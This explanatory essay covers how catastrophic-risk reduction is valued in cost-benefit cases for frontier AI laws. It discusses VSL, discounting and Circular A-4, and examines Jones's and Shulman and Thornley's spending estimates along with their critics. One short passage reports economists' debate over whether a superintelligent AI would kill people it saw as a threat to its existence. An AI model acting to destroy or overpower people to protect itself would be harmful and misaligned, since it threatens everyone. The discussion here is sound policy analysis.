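# Putting a dollar value on catastrophic-risk reduction in cost-benefit cases for frontier AI rules

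## How a cost-benefit case for a frontier AI rule is built

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by expressing its good and bad effects in money and comparing the totals. American regulators have used it for decades on car crashes, air pollution and similar hazards. More recently, economists, philosophers and think tanks have applied it to laws for the most capable AI systems. The main benefit of such laws would be a lower chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a great many people or destroys a very large amount of wealth. Some of these analysts conclude that the benefits would far exceed the costs, and others that the laws would cost more than they could save.

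A frontier AI rule is a law or regulation that binds developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American rules so far mostly require disclosure. A developer must report serious incidents to the government and publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes those duties and protects employees who raise alarms. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would create federal versions of these duties and add regular audits by independent firms. In July 2026, when the bill was still a discussion draft, Bullock (2026) called it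 the best federal framework yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but opposed passing it as written because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. The catastrophes in the cost-benefit debate are usually thousands of times larger, up to human extinction.

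### The value of a statistical life

Most of the benefit of a frontier AI rule would come from avoided deaths, so the analyst needs to put a dollar value on them. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In US practice, the VSL is about $10 million or more.

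Suppose two jobs require the same skills, but one causes one more death per 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Together, 10,000 workers in the riskier job earn an extra $10 million a year and suffer one extra death, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million ($1,000 divided by 1/10,000). Real jobs differ in more than danger, so economists use records for thousands of workers to fit an equation relating pay to the job's fatality rate, as well as education, age, region and other measurable factors. The risk premium is the part of pay that varies with the fatality rate when those other factors are held constant.

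Safety purchases give a second estimate. Someone who pays $200 for a device that cuts the chance of dying by 1 in 50,000 values safety at no less than $10 million per expected death avoided ($200 × 50,000).

Both kinds of evidence are imperfect. Workers and shoppers may misjudge the danger. People who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others do, or have fewer jobs to choose from. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty or exhausting, which also raises their pay. The name "value of a statistical life" can mislead too. A VSL of $10 million is the rate at which people in these studies traded money for small changes in their risk of death, not a price anyone accepted for a life, and it applies to changes of about that size.

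At that rate, 100 deaths are valued at $1 billion, so the higher death threshold in the state bills is equivalent to the damage threshold.

### Expected benefit and the sample rule

A frontier AI rule would only make a catastrophe less likely, and the catastrophe might never have come anyway. The analyst therefore counts an expected benefit:

expected benefit = baseline probability × effectiveness × loss

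The baseline probability is the chance of the catastrophe over a stated period without the rule. Effectiveness is the fraction of that probability that the rule removes. The loss is the number of deaths times the value of a statistical life (VSL), plus any economic damage the analyst chooses to include.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year for ten years, or $10 billion in total. That total must include everything society gives up because of the rule, including staff time, audits, and gains from AI that are lost or delayed. Suppose also that the rule reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill one million Americans. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. If the baseline probability is 1% over the decade and the rule cuts it by a tenth, the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10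 billion, which equals the rule's cost.

| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Loss | Effectiveness | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 5% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 340 million (all Americans) | $3,400 trillion | 10% | $3.4 trillion | $10 billion |

The rule fails the cost-benefit test at 5% effectiveness. If the catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans, the rule's benefits are 340 times its cost, and they would still be 3.4 times its cost if the effectiveness were a hundredth of what the table assumes. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. Wages and purchases provide some evidence on the VSL but none on the baseline probability or the effectiveness. An analyst who distrusts any figure for effectiveness can use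 break-even analysis, which works backwards from the cost to the risk reduction the rule would need.

The expected benefit is easier to defend than the loss in the last row. That loss, $3,400 trillion, looks absurd because it is roughly a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year, and nobody could ever pay it. A fall of 0.1 percentage points over ten years lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 10,000 a year. This is the same change as in the example of the two jobs, and the table values it at the same $1,000 per person per year. It is fair to ask whether Americans would really pay that much, but the question is about a risk of ordinary size. In the one-million case, the rule lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 340,000 over the decade, and the matching payment is about $3 a year.

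Livermore (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that when the catastrophe is human extinction, adding up the VSLs of everyone alive omits the loss of all the people who would have lived later. If future people matter at all, an analyst who counts only present people will understate the loss from extinction.

The baseline also has to include the laws already in force. A federal act would add to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose newer statute requires outside audits, so its benefit is the reduction in risk beyond what those laws achieve. Bullock reports a common view that the Great American AI Act would therefore add little, but disagrees, arguing that the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations, set minimum standards for the published frameworks and license the auditors on a scale that no state agency could manage. The draft act would also preempt some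 of the state laws, though lawyers disagree about how many. An estimate of its benefit should subtract the risk reduction those preempted laws would have provided.

### Discounting

The table treats a dollar in year ten as equal to a dollar today. Analysts usually discount future amounts, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime and people tend to prefer benefits sooner. They divide each amount by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the cost or benefit arrives. Over long periods, the choice of rate greatly affects the result. A $10 trillion loss fifty years away counts as about $3.7 trillion today at a rate of 2%, $2.3 trillion at 3% and $340 billion at 7%.

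For the sample rule, the effect of discounting depends on when the risk falls. If the 1% risk is spread evenly across the decade, each year brings $1 billion of cost and $1 billion of expected benefit, so any discount rate shrinks both equally and the rule still breaks even. If all the risk falls in the tenth year, the costs are still spread across the decade but the whole benefit comes at the end, and discounting makes the rule fail. With each year's amounts counted at year-end, a 3% rate leaves a benefit of $7.4 billion against a cost of $8.5 billion, and a 7% rate leaves $5.1 billion against $7.0 billion.

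### Who has to do the analysis

The White House has required US federal agencies to conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s, according to Leiserson's October 2026 proposal, *Reforming regulation*. The governing text is Executive Order 12866, which has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, according to Robinson, a Harvard specialist in the field. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, quotes the order's central test: where the statute allows, an agency may adopt a rule only after a reasoned finding that the benefits "justify the costs". "Justify" is looser than "exceed", so an agency can give weight to benefits that it could not price.

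The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) enforces the order. It is a small office inside the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines an economically significant rule as one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or one that would materially harm a sector, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, among other things. The sample rule, at $1 billion a year, would be at ten times the dollar threshold. The agency drafts the rule and its analysis, and OIRA reviews both and can press for changes. The analysis then joins the record that judges read if someone challenges the rule in court.

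Cost-benefit analysis suits some rules better than others because it treats a payment from one party to another as no net cost or benefit. Leiserson objects to this for tax and benefit rules, whose purpose is to move money. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one part of them, the only economic effect it identified in its analysis was $163 million saved in compliance costs. Frontier AI rules mostly avoid this problem because their purpose is to prevent harm. The convention affects only minor items such as fines, which are not a cost to society when a developer pays them to the state, although the hours its engineers spend on compliance are.

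OMB's instructions for cost-benefit analysis are in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003. The Biden administration finalized a thorough revision in November 2023. The Trump administration rescinded that revision by executive order in January 2025, and the economist Kenkel confirms that the order also reinstated the 2003 version. OMB carried this out in a memorandum of February 12, 2025. Its list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, contains no later one on the circular. There has been no sign of a replacement since, so the 2003 version is in force in December 2026.

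The difference matters for a frontier AI rule first through the discount rate. Under the 2003 circular, agencies show results at 3% and 7%. The 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), with lower rates for effects in the distant future. A rule against a danger decades away would have looked far better under the revision. Expert support for lower rates was qualified. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, which draws on a peer review of the draft for OMB, Cordes (2026) accepts that 7% was too high as a default but thinks 1.7% was too precise and relied on data from years when the Federal Reserve was holding interest rates down. Cordes would have preferred about 3%, with 2% as the low case and 4% or 5% as the high one.

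The two versions also differ on whom to count. The 2003 circular focuses the analysis on citizens and residents of the United States and has agencies report effects abroad separately, whereas the revision encouraged a global view. The sample rule follows the 2003 convention, so its largest case is 340 million deaths. That figure would omit about 96% of the dead in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Cordes suggests that an agency could show the full global figure as an upper bound and a reduced figure beside it, because Americans are willing to pay something to protect people in other countries, though probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit.

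This process starts only when an agency decides to regulate. OIRA reviews what agencies send it, so it normally has nothing to review when an agency does nothing about a hazard. Livermore argues that this, more than any flaw in the method, explains why catastrophic risks have largely escaped cost-benefit analysis. With dangers such as advanced AI or pandemics, he argues, the government is more likely to err by failing to act. He proposes a standing review, led by OIRA, that would look across the government for worthwhile steps against catastrophic risks and could recommend new legislation. It would build on OIRA's practice under George W. Bush of sending agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to take up measures that looked worth their cost.

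The executive order does not bind Congress or the state legislatures. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state statutes, so no federal office had to weigh their benefits against their costs. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act, OIRA could review the major regulations that the Commerce Department wrote under it, but Congress would already have made the main decision. Legislators usually see a fiscal estimate before they vote. The Congressional Budget Office projects how a bill would change federal spending and revenue and, for some bills, estimates the costs to companies. Its estimate for this bill would include the $100 million a year that the draft authorizes for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would run the audits, but would not put a value on the deaths the audits might prevent. Estimates of that value have come mostly from outside government.

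## The case for heavy spending from the value of present lives: Charles Jones's model

One of the largest of these outside estimates comes from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked whether advanced AI is worth developing at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop it and asks how much income a country should give up to lower the chance that the AI kills everyone. The answer is at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tries, and the average is about 8%. These results count only people alive today. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

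Jones circulated a first draft in January 2025. It became a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper and then a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The headline figures stayed the same, but some of the wording became more cautious. Jones described spending 1.8% of GDP as "likely optimal" in January, but wrote in March that it "could be optimal". Earlier versions referred to risks over the next decade, while the published chapter's abstract refers to the "next decade or two". The equations and results below come from the March 2025 version.

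### Covid-19 and the $100,000 figure

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. He puts its mortality rate at roughly 0.3%. In response, people stayed at home and businesses closed, which cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the chance of a catastrophe from AI is at least 0.3%, so a sacrifice of similar size could be worthwhile.

Jones gives this comparison only limited weight. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up. Also, the 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the 4% prevented. In the conference slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that Covid deaths were easy to identify and the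 costs of fighting the disease were well defined, whereas neither is true of AI risk so far.

The other starting point is the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million per expected death avoided, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This exceeds annual American GDP per person, about $85,000, because it reflects the value of all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. Spread over two decades, the spending comes to around 5% of GDP a year.

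But $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, so using it in the expected-benefit formula assumes an effectiveness of 100%. Jones's August 2025 slides mark the calculation "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" In his model, he tries to account for that effectiveness.

### How the model works

The model has a single decision-maker, who stands for the average American. There is one period in which to act, ten years long in the main case. The decision-maker divides income, y, between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. At the end of the period an existential catastrophe happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it happens, everyone dies. If it doesn't, people live out the rest of their lives, which have a value of V. The decision-maker chooses c and x to maximize

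u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, that people get from consumption, and β discounts the future. Spending more on safety means less consumption now and a better chance of enjoying everything that comes later. The best split is the one at which moving another dollar in either direction would gain nothing:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, times the discounted value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this into a formula for the share of income to spend, s:

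s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

So the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal η × δ × v, where δ is the risk, η is the elasticity (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption.

Jones fills in what he regards as low values. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. He takes the risk to be 1% over two decades. For the elasticity he uses 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would cut the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its current level. The product is

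0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Only the factor of 180 rests on evidence about what people pay for safety. Jones calls the elasticity plausible but gives no data for it. On slides from July 2025, he reached the same 1.8% with an elasticity ten times higher and a risk ten times lower (0.1 × 0.1% × 180), then returned to the original values in August. Because both inputs changed by a factor of ten between talks, the 1.8% is a rough illustration at best.

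The quick product also treats the elasticity as fixed, when it should depend on how much is already being spent. The full model therefore needs an equation for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The baseline probability, with no spending, is δ₀. The mitigable share, φ, is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. Because of the exponential term, each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before, and α sets how fast the risk falls as spending rises.

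α is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones sets it indirectly. He measures the effectiveness of spending by ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. In the main case, the baseline probability is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%.

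Two more assumptions lower the model's estimate of how much to spend. The first is that the catastrophe comes at the end of the ten years, when someone who is 40 today would have 30 years left instead of 40. That lowers the value of the life at stake to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The second is that each further cut in consumption hurts people more than the last.

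### Results

In the main case the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Baseline probability 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Baseline probability 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
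| Mitigable share 20% | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Mitigable share 80% | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of mitigable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of mitigable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of a statistical life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Catastrophe would come in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe would come in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
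| Future generations count | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Spending is above 5% in every row. It is lower when money is very effective than in the main case, because a smaller amount achieves most of the risk reduction. The last row adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice that of a 40-year-old today. Many people who care about the long-run future would add far more future people than that.

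Jones describes the case with a 0.5% baseline probability as roughly the Covid level. But the Covid rate he cites is 0.3%, for which his equation gives spending of only about 2.7% of GDP.

Changing one input at a time can hide what happens when several are unfavorable together, so Jones runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It solves the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, and every value within an input's range is equally likely. The baseline probability ranges from 0% to 2%, the mitigable share from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness of spending from 0% to 99%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

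Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the model's runs. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. Counting future generations raises the average to 18.4% and cuts the share of runs with zero spending to 15.0%. If the baseline probability can go as high as 10% and future people are given no weight, the average is 20.7% and spending is zero in 12.8% of runs.

These percentages depend on the ranges from which the inputs are drawn. When the baseline probability is drawn evenly from 0% to 2%, it falls below 0.1% in only one run out of twenty, so the average gives very little weight to the view that the risk is one in 10,000.

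Zero is the best answer when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Spend nothing if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

T is the number of years in the period. WTP is the amount people would pay to remove all of the mitigable risk, which is 60% of one year's GDP in the main case. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times lower, the left side would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing.

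### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

That test has a problem that also affects the main results. It makes sense for T to multiply the effect, because ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much, and the model counts only one year of lost consumption.

The mistake is easiest to see in dollars. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, too little to justify the spending. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person at today's income, for a reduction of a third of a percentage point that is worth about $33,000.

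The simpler $100,000 calculation does not have this problem because it divides the total by the number of years. Neither of the paper's two published conference discussions mentions the problem.

Charging the cost every year has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The quick product falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year. The best amount to spend becomes zero in the main case, and would be zero in well over half of the Monte Carlo runs. With the other main-case assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the baseline probability is above about 2.4%.

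The corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is higher, giving 8.3% of GDP a year at a baseline probability of 5% and 15.8% at 10%. Jones could defend such inputs, since he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Counting future generations as he does would also bring the answer back up to a few percent of GDP, even at a 1% risk. But his most frequent claim, that a 1% risk to people alive today is enough to justify heavy spending, does not hold with his own figures for the effectiveness of spending. He made this claim to Gilson, saying that even at 1% "we're willing to take actions that are economically large and meaningful".

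Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society would pay at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1% risk. In their comparison, the payment makes a good outcome certain. Their estimate is closer to Jones's $100,000 than to his model because it prices the removal of the whole risk and leaves open whether any amount of money could achieve that.

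### Responses from other economists

In *Existential AI risk*, an NBER discussion of Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts the main conclusion that society should invest much more, but doubts that the VSL measures what people will pay to prevent extinction. VSL studies cover dangers such as car crashes, which kill people one at a time. Spending to reduce those dangers also mostly protects whoever pays, whereas if one country prevents extinction, every other country benefits for free.

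Asteroids are a closer comparison, and Chevalier calculates what the United States has paid to guard against them. The chance of an impact that kills all or much of the American population is about 2.4 in a million per year. NASA has learned to track dangerous asteroids and showed in 2022 that it could push one off course. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, that prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

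This is good evidence of what governments do but weaker evidence of what protection is worth, because the calculation assumes that more money would have bought more safety at the same price. If NASA did the cheap and useful things first, then $750,000 is a minimum and the country might have paid more. The public isn't against the spending, either. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. She suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that AI will be even harder to judge because nobody can measure the chance of disaster. She also grants that Jones may be right about what a country ought to spend.

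Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, which is how the model values it. His other main concern is that, under deep uncertainty about the probabilities, a cautious planner might prepare for the worst case in a range of estimates instead of using a single number. That could raise spending if the worst case is a very high risk, or lower it if the worst case is that the money does nothing.

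The money could also do harm. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter's evidence was that many people in AI safety accuse others in the field of making the danger worse. Jones rules out this possibility by assuming in his equation that more spending always lowers the risk.

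Other critics question whether a superintelligent AI would want to kill anyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes the harm without considering what incentives such an AI would have to hurt or help people. The economist Joshua Gans made a related argument after the NBER conference where Jones presented his paper. Gans argued that people refuse to slow AI down because it is so valuable to them, which also means they have no reason to destroy it. In his view, a superintelligence that understood this would not see people as a threat to its existence, which he describes as the usual explanation for why it would kill us.

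That addresses only one version of the danger. Jones is at least as concerned about people using AI to design a lethal virus, and Gans agrees that malicious use deserves more attention. An AI could also wipe people out without feeling threatened by them, much as construction destroys an anthill.

Jones does not seem to have replied to these comments in print. In his later talks he makes the same argument but calls for less spending. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a slide deck from February, Jones (2026) says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety, a third of 1% of GDP. Gans took the same figure from the conference and described it as the price of reducing the risk significantly. Under the main-case assumptions, however, spending $100 billion a year for ten years would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.011 percentage points. This would avoid about 38,000 expected American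 deaths, a benefit worth about $380 billion, at a cost of $1 trillion. With a baseline probability of 5%, the benefit would be about $1.9 trillion and would exceed the cost.

### From spending to a rule

Jones's model does not by itself justify a frontier AI rule. It describes a person who gives up consumption to fund safety and an equation that converts that spending into lower risk, but it includes no companies or laws. SB 53, for example, imposes duties on developers but raises no money for safety research. The sample rule would cost $1 billion a year, or about 0.003% of GDP. It could be worth that cost even if large research budgets would be wasted, and the reverse is also possible. An analyst could borrow Jones's value for each point of risk removed, but would need separate evidence on how many points the rule removes.

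The model also leaves out the benefits lost if safety measures slow AI down. In the model, AI raises income just as fast however much the country spends on safety. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI-driven growth, since most of the safety measures in a prominent 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues would affect how AI develops. Gans goes further, saying that slowing AI down dramatically is the only known method for dealing with superintelligence. If he is right, the model omits the main cost of reducing the risk, which is the loss of what faster AI would have brought.

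Unlike a budget, a law could change the companies' incentives. Gilson reports Jones's view that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and may not make the world any safer. In the paper's conclusion, Jones says the labs' actions have huge effects on other people and asks whether the government should tax GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to fund safety research. That is the closest he comes to proposing a rule, and he doesn't work out how large the tax should be or how much it would reduce the risk.

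A tax or a law in one country would also affect what others do. Chevalier points out that other governments could rely on American safety research without paying for any. If the United States restricted AI development instead, some countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage, which would undo part of the benefit.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, comes closer to modeling regulation than Jones does. In Gan's model, a regulator decides how an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building better models and safety research. Giving more to safety means worse service for customers or slower progress. In Jones's model, it means lower consumption across the whole economy. In one of Gan's scenarios, the regulator takes the computing power from customers, mostly early on, and the probability of catastrophe falls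 from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting probability. Gan says these numbers follow from judgments about the risk that go into the model and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

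## The case that standard government appraisal already justifies action: Shulman and Thornley

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) that governments can use the cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use, without a new economic model like the one Jones built. Applying that analysis, they conclude that the United States should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They direct the argument partly at longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. Many longtermists want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the enormous number of people who could live later, but Shulman and Thornley think the interests of people now alive are enough reason to prevent it.

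### Posner and Matheny

The American judge Richard Posner made an early attempt to price extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner reached a cost of $600 trillion by counting six billion deaths, doubling the number to allow for people who would never be born, and valuing each life at $50,000. He accepted the usual VSL of a few million dollars for ordinary risks, but cut it a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks.

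The cut has the odd result that human extinction costs less than a smaller and more likely asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people. Posner valued lives lost in the smaller strike at $2 million each, for a total of $3,000 trillion, five times his $600 trillion figure for extinction. Parson found none of the reasons for the cut persuasive. Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, went further and treated the $600 trillion figure as unintended proof that such pricing is absurd.

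Posner used these figures for what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the government's yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause to get the yearly probability that the spending implies. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Dividing that by a loss of $3,000 trillion gives a chance of roughly 1 in 800 million, while the estimated chance of the smaller strike was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the country should spend more. Parson agreed about asteroids but pointed out that the method leaves out how much the spending would reduce the danger. If nothing could lower the probability, the right amount to spend would be zero, however large the loss.

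Posner set aside superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance, but he did examine a danger that resembles the dispute over frontier AI rules. A few people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could start a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth, although most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely. Posner first estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million. At a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year, the expected loss over ten years was about $500 million, so the collider failed the cost-benefit test. At the 1-in-500-million upper bound from a European assessment, the expected loss was $10 million and the collider passed easily. Parson doubted that estimates so easily changed would settle the matter, since the only evident way to limit the risk was to restrict the research itself.

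*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated that preventing an extinction-level asteroid strike would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, whose advisory board Matheny sat on. The figure was so low because Matheny counted all future human lives, but he also noted that the case for asteroid defense didn't depend on them. Even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, he wrote, ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on it (quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?*, 2020).

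Shulman and Thornley rely entirely on the second kind of reasoning. They object to the first kind, in which an analyst counts future generations to get a very low cost per life saved, then compares it with the thresholds that governments use for ordinary programs. They argue that a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

### The calculation

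Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the baseline probability they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Ord's AI figure is for existential catastrophe, which by his definition can include outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Treating all of it as a risk of mass death may therefore overstate the death toll.

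Their package of measures would run for ten years:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefense measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
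| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the whole package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which is about 5% of their baseline risk.

The rest is arithmetic. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills five billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points:

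- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected deaths avoided
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley chose values that work against their conclusion. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, whose main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. The 7% discount rate is the higher of the two that agencies must use. They also assume the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. The benefit still exceeds the cost by more than half.

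The $646 billion includes benefits to Americans born during the decade. When Shulman and Thornley count only those alive in 2025, about 80% of the benefit remains. The table compares this case and others with a cost of $400 billion. Some of the cases come from the chapter, and the rest follow from its formula.

| Change from the main case | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | 1.6 |
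| Count only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, VSL $11.8 million, discount rate 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| $100,000 per healthy year of life instead of a VSL | $412 billion | 1.0 |
| $50,000 per healthy year of life instead of a VSL | $206 billion | 0.5 |

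The last two rows use a metric from health care. American researchers often cite $50,000 per healthy year as the most a treatment should cost, and at that value the package fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that the threshold dates from the mid-1990s, that updating it for inflation and growth would take it past $100,000, and that many of the measures in the package would pass separately even at $50,000.

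### What the package would do about AI

Only about 3% of the money is for AI, although AI makes up more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. This share would fund alignment research, which aims to make even very powerful AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work so that people can supervise their training better. It would also fund work on the norms, policies and institutions that could make AI development safer, known as AI governance. A separate nuclear measure would commit the United States to keeping AI out of the systems that control its nuclear weapons.

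As with Jones's safety spending, none of this is a frontier AI rule, so anyone using the argument to support a rule would have to add forgone benefits to the rule's cost. Shulman and Thornley recognize that cost elsewhere in the chapter, warning that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of better consumer goods and cures for diseases.

### Weak parts and a guessed effect

Critics of an early draft objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test on average even if some of its measures fail. Analysts normally apply the test to each measure and to each increase in its budget. Because the package's benefits average only 1.6 times its costs, even moderate differences between the measures would leave some with costs greater than their benefits, and the government should drop those.

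Shulman and Thornley's own reasoning adds to the problem, because they explain that safety measures often reduce each other's value. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens is 1% this decade, and that safer laboratory practice and the monitoring network would each halve it. Either one alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point, so it would be worth half as much for the same cost.

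Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should examine the measures separately, but replied that the main case is so cautious that each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test under more reasonable assumptions. The published chapter includes some of these assumptions. For example, Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1.

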